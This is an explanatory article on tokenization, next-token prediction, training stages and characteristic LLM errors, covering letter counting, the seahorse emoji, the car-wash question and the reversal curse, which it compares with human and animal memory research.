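# Errors That Large Language Models Make and Human Readers Do Not

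## How a language model reads and writes text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, adds one to the text, and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to write software, translate, answer questions and do mathematics, sometimes as well as good professionals do. The models also make some mistakes that a competent human reader would hardly ever make. A model may state a fact correctly but fail to answer a question that asks for the same fact in reverse. It may miscount the letters in a common word, or change its answer because somebody moved a line break.

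Researchers collect such errors partly because people rely on language models, and partly because a strange error gives evidence about the process that produced it. Interpreting that evidence requires some knowledge of a model's input and output, and of how training shapes the steps between them.

### From letters to token numbers

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text that a person types into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model receives these numbers instead of the text. According to the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 100,277 entries, and the later GPT-5 has one of 200,019.

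Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, a procedure first used to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation programs, whose word lists of 30,000 to 50,000 entries left out new names and long German compounds. The procedure starts with single characters (in most current versions, the 256 possible values of a byte). It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new symbol, then counts again. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) works through the example string aaabdaaabac. Replacing aa with Z gives ZabdZabac, replacing ab with Y gives ZYdZYac, and replacing ZY with X gives XdXac, which shortens the string from eleven symbols to five. Building a real tokenizer takes tens of thousands of merges,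 often using a different collection of text from the one that later trains the model. The list of merges is then fixed, and new text goes through the same merges in the same order, with no further counting.

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, according to the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024). These numbers are arbitrary labels, so nothing about 15717 indicates that it stands for five letters, two of them r. The model uses each number to look up a vector in a table. The vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers adjusted during training, and it carries information about spelling only if spelling helped the model predict some of the training text. *CUTE* (2024), a test of how well models handle the characters inside their tokens, also notes that models have no direct access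 to those characters and can only infer them. A model therefore has to learn a word's spelling, much as it learns the word's meaning, which is one reason models have trouble counting letters.

Tokenizers split words based on frequency, not grammar or syllables. According to the online guide *Tokenization*, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "belie" and "vable" when the word stands alone. With a space in front, as in an ordinary sentence, the whole word is a single token. Many words have two entries, one with a leading space and one without. *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that the two entries for "February" have different numbers, though they look the same on the page. The splits also vary between tokenizers. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the split of "strawberry" as "st", "raw", "berry".

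A string can usually be spelled in several ways with the same vocabulary, but the tokenizer produces only one of them. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) lists examples from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "the" as token 1169, although "t" (83) followed by "he" (258) would also spell it. It splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", even though "Th" and "ing" are both in the vocabulary. Readers who expect the tokenizer to split text into sensible pieces will often be wrong about where the boundaries fall.

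A model can be built to read letters or bytes instead of tokens, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) studies models that read raw bytes. The main obstacle is the extra computation. Writing "The capital of Spain is Madrid" takes 6 predictions in tokens and 25 in letters (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, 2025). The ordinary tokenizer in *Byte Language Models* averages about 4.56 bytes per token, so the same text would be about four and a half times as long in bytes. A standard model also compares positions in the text with one another, and the computation for this grows with the square of the length, so that part would take about twenty times as much computation.

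### Predicting the next token

What a language model computes is a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, uses the phrase "Thanks for all the": the model assigns a probability to "fish", and likewise to every other entry in its vocabulary, and together the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text x, made up of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on:

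p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The sign ∏ means "multiply over all positions t", and the bar means "given". Take "Cats sleep." as three tokens, "Cats", " sleep" and the full stop, with invented numbers. Suppose that a text begins with "Cats" with probability 0.01, that " sleep" follows "Cats" with probability 0.05, and that a full stop follows "Cats sleep" with probability 0.4. Then

p("Cats sleep.") = 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0002.

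If " vote" replaces " sleep" and everything else stays the same, the product falls to 0.00000004, five thousand times less, because the model gives " vote" a probability of 0.00001 after "Cats". The new sentence is false, but the formula contains no term for truth, so a true sentence in unusual words would also get a low probability. The probability of the right answer as a string does affect how often models give it.

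The formula also operates on tokens, while people who use a model think in characters. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) attributes much confusing model behaviour to this mismatch.

To write, the program picks a token from the distribution, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the distribution before the draw. Values below 1 sharpen it, and values above 1 flatten it. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Experimenters often set the temperature to zero, which in practice means always taking the top candidate, so that a wrong answer is not just an unlucky draw. The program adds the chosen token to the text, the model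 computes a new distribution, and this repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end. A model that generates each token based on those before it is called autoregressive.

### Inside the transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes how they process text. Each token enters as its vector from the table, combined with a second vector that encodes its position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model and 126 in the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions. The layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the results into weights, and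 uses these to compute a weighted sum of the values. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the incoming vector rather than overwriting it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the probability distribution over the vocabulary.

Barolo's example is the word "bank", which starts with the same vector in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank" but has a different vector in each after passing through the model's layers. In both sentences, the words that clarify its meaning come before it. They must come first to affect its vector, because an autoregressive model computes the vector at each token from only that token and the ones before it. Later positions can use new information, but the model does not revise the earlier vectors, whereas a person might reread the start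 of a sentence and reinterpret it.

### Weights and context

A fact can reach a model's answer through the model's weights or through its context. The weights are the model's parameters, many billions of numbers in a large model, including the table of token vectors and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same during a conversation. The context is the text the model is working from: instructions, the user's question, any pasted document, and the model's own output so far. It has a maximum length, which Barolo gives as 400,000 tokens for GPT-5, with 272,000 for input. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024, so anything more recent has to come in through the context, whether a user pastes it or a search tool fetches it.

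The difference matters a great deal for experiments, because a model can answer a question correctly when the relevant fact is in the prompt but fail when it has only been trained on that fact. Suppose a researcher invents a composer, Ana Brandt, and an opera, *Glass Harbour*. If she writes "Ana Brandt composed *Glass Harbour*" in the prompt and asks about it there, attention can carry information directly from that sentence to the answer. If she instead fine-tunes the model on the sentence (trains it further on a small set of examples) and then asks with nothing else in the context, the answer depends on how the fine-tuning changed the weights.

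### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model practices next-token prediction on an enormous amount of text. One public collection, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens, and by Barolo's figures 85.3% of it is web text from the archive Common Crawl. At each position the model produces its distribution, and the training program compares this with the token that actually came next, so nobody has to label the text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the invented example, a probability of 0.05 for " sleep" gives a penalty of about 3.0, and raising it to 0.10 would reduce the penalty to about 2.3. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection.

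This stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. If it is given an instruction, it may well produce more instructions, since such a text might continue that way. Developers therefore follow with instruction tuning, which uses the same penalty as before but on examples that pair a request with a good response. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early system, used roughly 13,000 such demonstrations by human writers, and later systems use up to millions, many of them machine-made. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People rank alternative responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the training program adjusts the language model to make responses with high predicted scores more probable.

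Reasoning models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. The model writes out a long solution, and the training rewards it if the final answer is correct. Unlike in pretraining, where every position has a right token, the model can reach the answer by any series of steps, and the series that succeed become more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 this way, after first training it on a small set of worked examples.

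### Chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before its answer. These steps help because the model has a fixed number of layers, so if it must give its answer in the very next token, it has only one pass through them to work it out. If it writes an intermediate result first, that result becomes part of the context, and every later token can draw on it through attention. Barolo illustrates this with a sum about a man called Roger, who has 5 balls and buys 2 more. The text sets out "5 + 2 = 7" before giving the answer. A sum this small does not need the intermediate step, but when a problem has twenty dependent steps, writing them out can determine whether the model reaches the answer.

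Researchers first got models to write out reasoning steps by putting worked examples in the prompt, and reasoning models now do so without such examples. Users often see these steps, or a summary of them, next to the answer. The steps are evidence of how the model reached its answer, but not necessarily an accurate record, because rewarding a model for correct final answers does not test whether the written steps produced them.

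### Looking inside: probes and activation patching

Two methods examine the computation more directly, through the activations, the vectors that pass between the layers while a model runs. One method uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors. They might collect the vectors for several thousand tokens, label each token by whether it contains an r, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If it does much better than chance on the test tokens, the vectors carry information about the letter r, but the model may not use that information when someone asks it to count r's. The probe may also have learned something correlated with the label, so careful researchers train a second probe on scrambled labels for comparison. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

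Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a particular activation. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Spain is" and replaces the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Madrid", the stored activation carried information that affects the answer. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows where such information is located for those prompts, though the locations may differ for others. A swap that changes nothing is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use that part, because other parts can sometimes compensate. A swap can also put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Even when the result is clear, finding out what the model computes at that location takes further work.

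## What makes an error inhuman

A failure signature is a systematic pattern of errors, tied to stated conditions, that helps to identify the process behind it. Neurologists rely on such patterns. For example, a patient who can write a sentence but cannot read it back probably has damage in one particular part of the brain. A language model's failure signature is inhuman if people with the relevant competence do not make the error under the same conditions, and if the error is predictable from how the system was built or trained.

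"Under the same conditions" matters because competence, what someone can do in principle, can differ from performance, what they do in given circumstances. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites developmental psychology, where infants can fail a task because of limited memory or motor control even though they have the ability being studied. So people and models should get the same question, time and tools. They can't get the same input format, because the model receives token numbers instead of letters, and a person given only the token numbers for "strawberry" couldn't count the r's either. But the user typed a word, and the tokenizer is part of the system, so it is one of the causes of the error and the comparison still applies.

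A systematic error recurs under the same conditions, on new examples as well as old ones. A typing slip doesn't, and neither does a wrong answer from an unlucky random draw, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of a systematic error. Requiring that something predict the error keeps the category from becoming a list of unrelated oddities. For example, a tokenizer that hides spelling gives a reason to expect trouble with letters in general, even if nobody has tested a word like "strawberry".

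### Errors that fall outside the definition

An error caused by plain ignorance is not inhuman. A model whose training data ended in September 2024 cannot know from its weights who won an election in 2025, and neither could a person who had been out of contact since then. To rule out ignorance, a researcher has to ask for the same knowledge in another way. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 tasks that are impossible for some everyday reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers to prompt a calculation. They then took cases in which a model had recognised the problem but gone along with the task anyway, and asked about the underlying fact separately. The models often answered correctly. This is decent evidence against ignorance in those cases, but weaker evidence about cases in which a model did the whole calculation without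 objecting.

Invented facts, which researchers call hallucinations, are a broader category, and people produce them too. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) compares them with false memories and optical illusions, which also result from normal processing. An invented fact can still be part of an inhuman signature. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) lists the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails at questions that require "B is A", among the causes of hallucination. If such a model answers the reversed question with a wrong name, the name is an invented fact, and the signature is the combination of that error with a correct answer to the same question asked in the original direction.

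Models often solve one version of a problem and fail another with the same structure, but people do this too. Some researchers take the unevenness in models as evidence that they match patterns instead of reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions, and found unevenness in both. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models alike say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, both often fail to choose "colder". (Some of these items are arguable, since soup straight from the fridge would not get colder.) People averaged 71% correct. When a second group of 70 people later saw the questions they had missed, they tended to make the same errors, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did better than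 people, at 90% and 87%, but they matched the human pattern less closely than gemma-4-12b, a much smaller model that got 61%.

The best-documented errors that models share with people are content effects, in which the subject matter of a logical problem changes how well someone reasons about it. Suppose that all students read, and that some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, but people often accept the argument because its conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested both people and models on newly written problems of this kind. On the syllogisms, people and every model tested were more accurate when the conclusion was both valid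 and believable, or neither. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, are now old.

Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task, a puzzle with four cards. The cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it, but most people pick D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show drinks and ages. Several of the models also did better with realistic rules. In earlier research that Lampinen and colleagues cite, fewer than half of mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved the version with letters and numbers. People with the relevant competence therefore make the error under the same conditions, so it is not inhuman when a model makes it.

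### Measuring whether two readers make the same errors

Two readers can score the same and show the same bias, yet miss different questions. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One was the n-back task, where the subject must report when an item repeats the one a fixed number of steps earlier. People are prone to false alarms when an item repeats at the wrong distance. The models showed that effect too, but they also raised many false alarms at items that repeated nothing relevant.

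Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the overlap with a quantity they call error consistency. Both readers answer the same questions, and the researcher counts how often they agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement arises by chance. If the readers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

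Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible. The formula is Cohen's kappa, long in use for comparing human raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two readers who each get 80 of 100 questions right would, by chance, both be right on 64 and both be wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68%. If they agree on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and they both missed 12 questions rather than the 4 expected by chance. If they never missed the same question, they would agree on only 60%, and κ would be −0.25.

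Geirhos and colleagues applied this method to image recognition, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other. The method can also be used on language models, but these figures don't apply to them because they come from older image networks.

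A high κ does not establish that two readers work alike. Geirhos and colleagues call shared errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, and give the example of two different sorting algorithms that always return the same list. Kappa also depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that models and people could fail the same digit-recall trials but make different kinds of mistakes. In one setup, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the correct number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models typically reproduced the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do.

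Showing that an error is inhuman requires human answers to the same questions, which researchers often don't collect. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models and found that only 32.4% of the benchmark articles compared results with a human baseline. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends testing people on the exact items and wording that the models get, and stating who those people were. Without such data, someone who claims that no human would get a question wrong is relying on intuition when they already know the answer.

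### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji. According to the informal *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), people began trying other models after a post on X in September 2025 showed ChatGPT getting this wrong. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reported that GPT-5 also got it wrong and Claude did little better.

Many people are also sure that a seahorse emoji exists. The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, who suggests that models may have picked up the belief from people in the training data. Or both may have generalised from the many other sea animals that do have an emoji. A seahorse emoji was once proposed, but it was rejected in 2018. False memories that many people share are called the Mandela effect. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) traces the term to Fiona Broome, a paranormal researcher who found that hundreds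 of people shared her false memory that Nelson Mandela, who died in 2013, had died in prison in the 1980s.

So the belief itself is not an inhuman error. But its cause may differ between people and models, which is why *Mandela-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models notice changes to familiar images, uses the term only as an analogy.

The model's failure when it tries to print a seahorse emoji is a better candidate. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reports an explanation by Brian Huang. To print a token, a model has to build a vector similar to that token's output vector. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token matches, but the model has to output one anyway, so it prints something else. If Huang is right, this failure can be predicted from the architecture, as can similar failures for other plausible emoji that don't exist. A person who shares the false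 belief that the emoji exists would look through the emoji keyboard, find no seahorse and give up. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the model can't look through its vocabulary that way.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) names the assistants as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

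In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose "drive", the right answer. Over ten tries each, 5 were right every time and 33 never were. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single try, arguing that walking burns calories and food takes energy to produce, so driving pollutes less. In the ten further tries it made the same argument but chose "walk" each time.

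People make this error too, though it looks perfectly inhuman. Opper gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% correctly said "drive", a far lower figure than Wunderlich had expected. They had two buttons and little reason to think hard, but that is what testing people under "the same conditions" means. On this evidence, most models differ from people only in how often they make the error, though that difference is large.

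Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found a more distinctive pattern when they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open-weight models. A person who has seen that the car must be there should say "drive" at every distance. The models' preference for walking instead faded with distance along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. Six of the models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, said "drive" at 100 metres, but its curve had the same shape and only started from a weaker preference for walking, so its correct answer is not much evidence that it took the car into account.

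Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which one small edit removes the hidden requirement, for example by changing a couch to a lamp. Human raters chose the action that the requirement calls for in 96.5% of ratings when it applied and 9.8% when it didn't. These figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep in the test. Nine of the ten models, in versions available in July 2026, distinguished the two cases less well than the raters. They mostly erred by applying a requirement that was absent, but they still missed requirements of the car-wash type. On average, the models answered that one should drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car.

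The pattern is systematic, and the distance curves may well be inhuman, but confirming that would require testing human subjects over a range of distances. The cause is less clear. Wunderlich's explanation is that models have learned to associate short distances with walking and can't override the association. This is plausible, but Wunderlich proposed it after the failure was known, and Li and colleagues make no claim about what the models compute internally. A stronger test would change the training, for instance by removing advice about short trips, and predict beforehand how much the distance at which models switch from walking to driving should change.

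## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

Researchers can test a suspected cause much better when they control what a model learns. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this by fine-tuning models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could often describe Barrington when given her name, but they could not name her when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

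A wrong answer alone does not establish the failure, because a model can learn a fact weakly and still prefer another answer. The definition therefore uses probabilities. Suppose that a model has trained on "n is d", where n is a name and d a description, and let r be some other name picked at random. The model has the reversal curse if, on average,

p(n | d) ≤ p(r | d)

When a model trained on "n is d" is given the description d, the right name n is no more likely than a random name. Likewise, a model trained on "d is n" does not produce the description when given the name. The definition covers autoregressive models that have learned the fact in their weights.

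Berglund and colleagues point out that people often state a fact in both orders. Someone who writes that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may well begin a later sentence with "The first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". So a text that contains "A is B" is more likely to contain "B is A" too, and a good predictor of text should learn this regularity even if it cannot reason logically. They partly accept the objection that the missing inference is no surprise because a language model learns what people write, not what follows logically from it. They add that a model might have made the inference without its output showing it.

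### Invented celebrities and reversed instructions

For the main experiment, GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, and the researchers paired them at random. One group of 30 facts always put the name first, and another 30 always put the description first. A further group appeared in both orders, so the models could learn that facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings per order. The researchers then tested the models on new questions and sentence openings, with the temperature at zero.

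The largest model, GPT-3-175B, did well when the question matched the order of training. It gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts about description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of prompts about name-first facts. The second score is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly. In the reverse direction, the scores were 0.1% for description-first facts and 0.0% for name-first facts. Random guessing among thirty names would have been right 3.3% of the time.

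Berglund and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. None of the twelve runs showed a significant difference. A test of only 30 facts could have missed a small benefit, but in eleven of the runs the random name was slightly more probable on average, so the results do not suggest even weak learning.

Berglund and colleagues also tried to eliminate the failure by varying the training settings, switching to Meta's Llama-1, and enlarging the data to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each. The small GPT-3 model trained on this larger set scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. A fair worry about all these results is that fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences is not much like pretraining. But Berglund and colleagues cite work by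 Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found the same complete failure.

Another experiment used instructions instead of facts. One set of training sentences had the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and the other had the form "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". For example, the question might be "What was your favorite book as a child?" and the answer *Charlotte's Web*. Each set had 1,100 question-answer pairs, and for 1,000 of them the training data also showed the question followed by its answer, to illustrate what the instruction meant. The researchers then asked the other 100 questions. Three sizes of Llama-1 got more than 80% right when the instructions put the question first, and less than 7% when they put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were probably luck, since a model can pick a trained answer that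 happens to suit the question.

I find this experiment particularly informative, because the two instructions mean the same thing.

A model needs no logical step to get from a fact stated in one direction to the same fact stated in the other. Only the word order differs, and that was enough to prevent the learning from carrying over.

### Tom Cruise's mother

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the failure in facts that GPT-4 already knew. They asked it for the mothers and fathers of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. It found the child for 33% of the pairs, counting a pair as a success if at least one of ten attempts was right. (A chart caption in the same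 paper gives 28%.)

This is only indirect evidence for the reversal curse, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4 was trained on. When it named the child correctly, it may have been trained on a text that put the parent first, so its 33% accuracy does not show that it reversed any facts. When it failed, it may have done so for other reasons, for example because OpenAI had trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. To check this, Berglund and colleagues ran the test on Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent.

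The two percentages also have different bases, since the 79% covers all the celebrities and the 33% covers only parents whom GPT-4 had already named. This selection exaggerates the gap if recall is patchy in both directions, because every pair in the second test is one that GPT-4 got right in the first. The Llama-1 models showed a similar gap on pairs that weren't chosen based on their own answers, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The fine-tuning experiments avoid all these problems and are the main evidence for the reversal curse.

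### When the answer is already in the context

The failure disappears when the model can read the fact in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with three worked examples, followed by a statement to reverse. Every model size scored 100%, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% on description-first facts. The difficulty arises when a model has to retrieve the name from its weights, probably because training on a sentence teaches it to predict later words from earlier ones and not the reverse.

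Multiple-choice questions fall between these cases, since the right answer is in the context but the fact that connects it to the question is not. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities. They tested the models with open-ended questions, scored by word overlap, and with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The ranges below cover the six models.

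| Order in training | Given in the question | Wanted | Free answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | Description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | Name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description | Name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Name | Description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

After training on sentences that put the name first, the models could hardly ever produce the name, but they usually recognised it in a list. Lin and colleagues see this as a counterexample to the claim that models fail to grasp that A and B are the same. They suggest that the models have trouble recalling a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it.

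A model could also choose correctly among four names without any backward association, by recalling each name's description in the direction it learned and picking the name whose description matches. The results for description-first facts fit this explanation well. The models had never learned to go from those names to their descriptions, and they did no better than guessing, even though they could produce the same names about nine times in ten when no options were listed.

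Lin and colleagues found that the models tend to start from names. When they asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, most of the facts the models recalled had a name as the subject. In the training data, for example, Uriah Hawthorne composed the symphony "Abyssal Melodies", but a model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, had composed it, and chose him. A person who could name Hawthorne unprompted would be unlikely to lose that ability when shown his name in a list. This may be a stranger error than the reversal curse, though the models are old and fairly small, and none is a reasoning model.

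### Facts that cannot simply be turned round

A model should not simply swap the names in every statement it reads. Every relation between two things has a converse, but stating it often requires a different word. If Ann is Ben's mother, for example, then Ben is Ann's child. Swapping the names alone can make a true statement false. *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically* (Popov, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of John loving Mary, who may not love him. Swapping the names is safe only for symmetric relations, such as being married to someone or being identical with something.

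This difference can be easy to miss when both sentences use the verb "to be". "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" states an identity, because only one person fits the description. "Valentina Tereshkova was a cosmonaut" puts her in a group, so the question "Who was a cosmonaut?" has many right answers, and a model that replied "Yuri Gagarin" would be correct. General rules cannot be reversed either. Rain makes the street wet, but a street may also be wet because a cleaning lorry has washed it.

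A fair test needs a fact that implies its converse and a reversed question with one right answer. The invented celebrities meet both conditions, since each description was meant to fit one person. Facts about real celebrities' parents meet only the first, because a celebrity's mother may have other children, so Berglund and colleagues asked for any child and allowed GPT-4 ten attempts.

### Word pairs and the alphabet

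Berglund and colleagues compared their models with people only by drawing on earlier research on memory. In much of that research, people study random word pairs, such as "baker" and "mountain", then see one word and try to recall the other. They see the first word of the pair in a forward test and the second in a backward test.

Psychologists long assumed that forward recall, remembering the second word of a pair when given the first, was easier than the reverse. Kahana reports in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* that Asch and Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that earlier experiments had produced this advantage by accident, because people practised saying the second word of each pair and so had it more readily available. They proposed that a learned pair is a single unit, which either word can bring back. In experiments that decade, Murdock found nearly identical recall in both directions,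 whether people had seen the pairs once or three times.

Two separate links of equal strength would produce the same equal averages as a single unit, so Kahana tested each pair twice to distinguish the two possibilities. If one link serves both directions, success on the forward test should predict success on the backward test, with a correlation of 1, whereas independent links would give 0. The correlation was close to 1. Aenugu and Huber warn that such data can make memory look more symmetric than it is, because some people have better memories and some pairs are easier. Their warning matters for theories of how memory stores a pair, but the comparison with models requires only that people recall random pairs about as well backward as forward.

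Facts about celebrities, however, are meaningful pairs, which people recall differently from random ones. Popov and colleagues had people learn 30 unrelated pairs and 30 related ones, such as "hunter" and "forest", then tested them repeatedly in alternating directions, showing them the complete pair again after each test. Recall of unrelated pairs improved at every test, which suggests that practice in one direction also strengthened the other. Recall of related pairs improved only when the same direction was tested again, so people may also store a meaningful relation as two separate links. Even so, when the direction changed, recall of related pairs stayed at about the level of the previous test.

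Direction has a clearer effect on longer sequences. Most people can recite the alphabet quickly, but are much slower backwards. Berglund and colleagues mention this only as an anecdote, but in the experiments reported in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, Kahana and Caplan (2002) found better forward than backward recall for groups of three words and for longer lists.

The alphabet may be the better comparison, because a model also learns its text as a sequence. But someone who cannot immediately say which letter comes before M can slowly work it out by reciting from H. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no human ordering effect as stark as the one in their models. A person who memorised "Daphne Barrington is the director" as sounds in an unknown language might do as badly as GPT-3, but a person who understands the sentence learns something about both Daphne Barrington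 and the work she directed. The obvious test is to give people the same invented facts and the same questions. It would also measure how far people fall short of perfect reversal, which the word-pair studies cannot do.

### Monkeys, pigeons and people who reverse too much

Other animals do much worse than people at reversing what they have learned. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity in 55 people and four macaque monkeys, so neither had to give an answer. The subjects were repeatedly presented with an object and a label in a fixed order. The label was a spoken nonsense word for some subjects and an abstract shape for others. In the scanner, they occasionally got a wrong pairing, either in the familiar order or in reverse. A stronger brain response to wrong pairings than to right ones indicated that the subject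 was surprised, and so had learned the association.

People showed surprise in both directions, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two directions. The monkeys showed surprise only in the direction they had learned. With spoken labels, two monkeys needed about 960 further exposures to each pair before they showed any learning. With shapes as labels and rewards tied to the objects, three monkeys learned quickly, but still only in one direction.

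The experiment tested only four monkeys, and its human subjects had spent their lives using words and numbers. But schooling can hardly explain the whole difference, because infants of four to five months also showed surprise in both directions in an earlier experiment that van Kerkoerle and colleagues cite. The researchers also describe 20 baboons that learned pairs of shapes to above 80% accuracy but fell to 54%, near chance, when the order was reversed. Ai, a chimpanzee famous for learning numerals, at first needed separate training in each direction. Some animals, including a sea lion and a beluga whale, are exceptions, so the difference between people and other animals may not be absolute.

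Some of the human advantage may come from the design of the experiments. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) cites a review by Chartier and Fagot of 37 studies of people. The review concluded that nearly all the studies had helped their participants, for instance by showing both items at once or wording the instructions to suggest that the pairs worked both ways.

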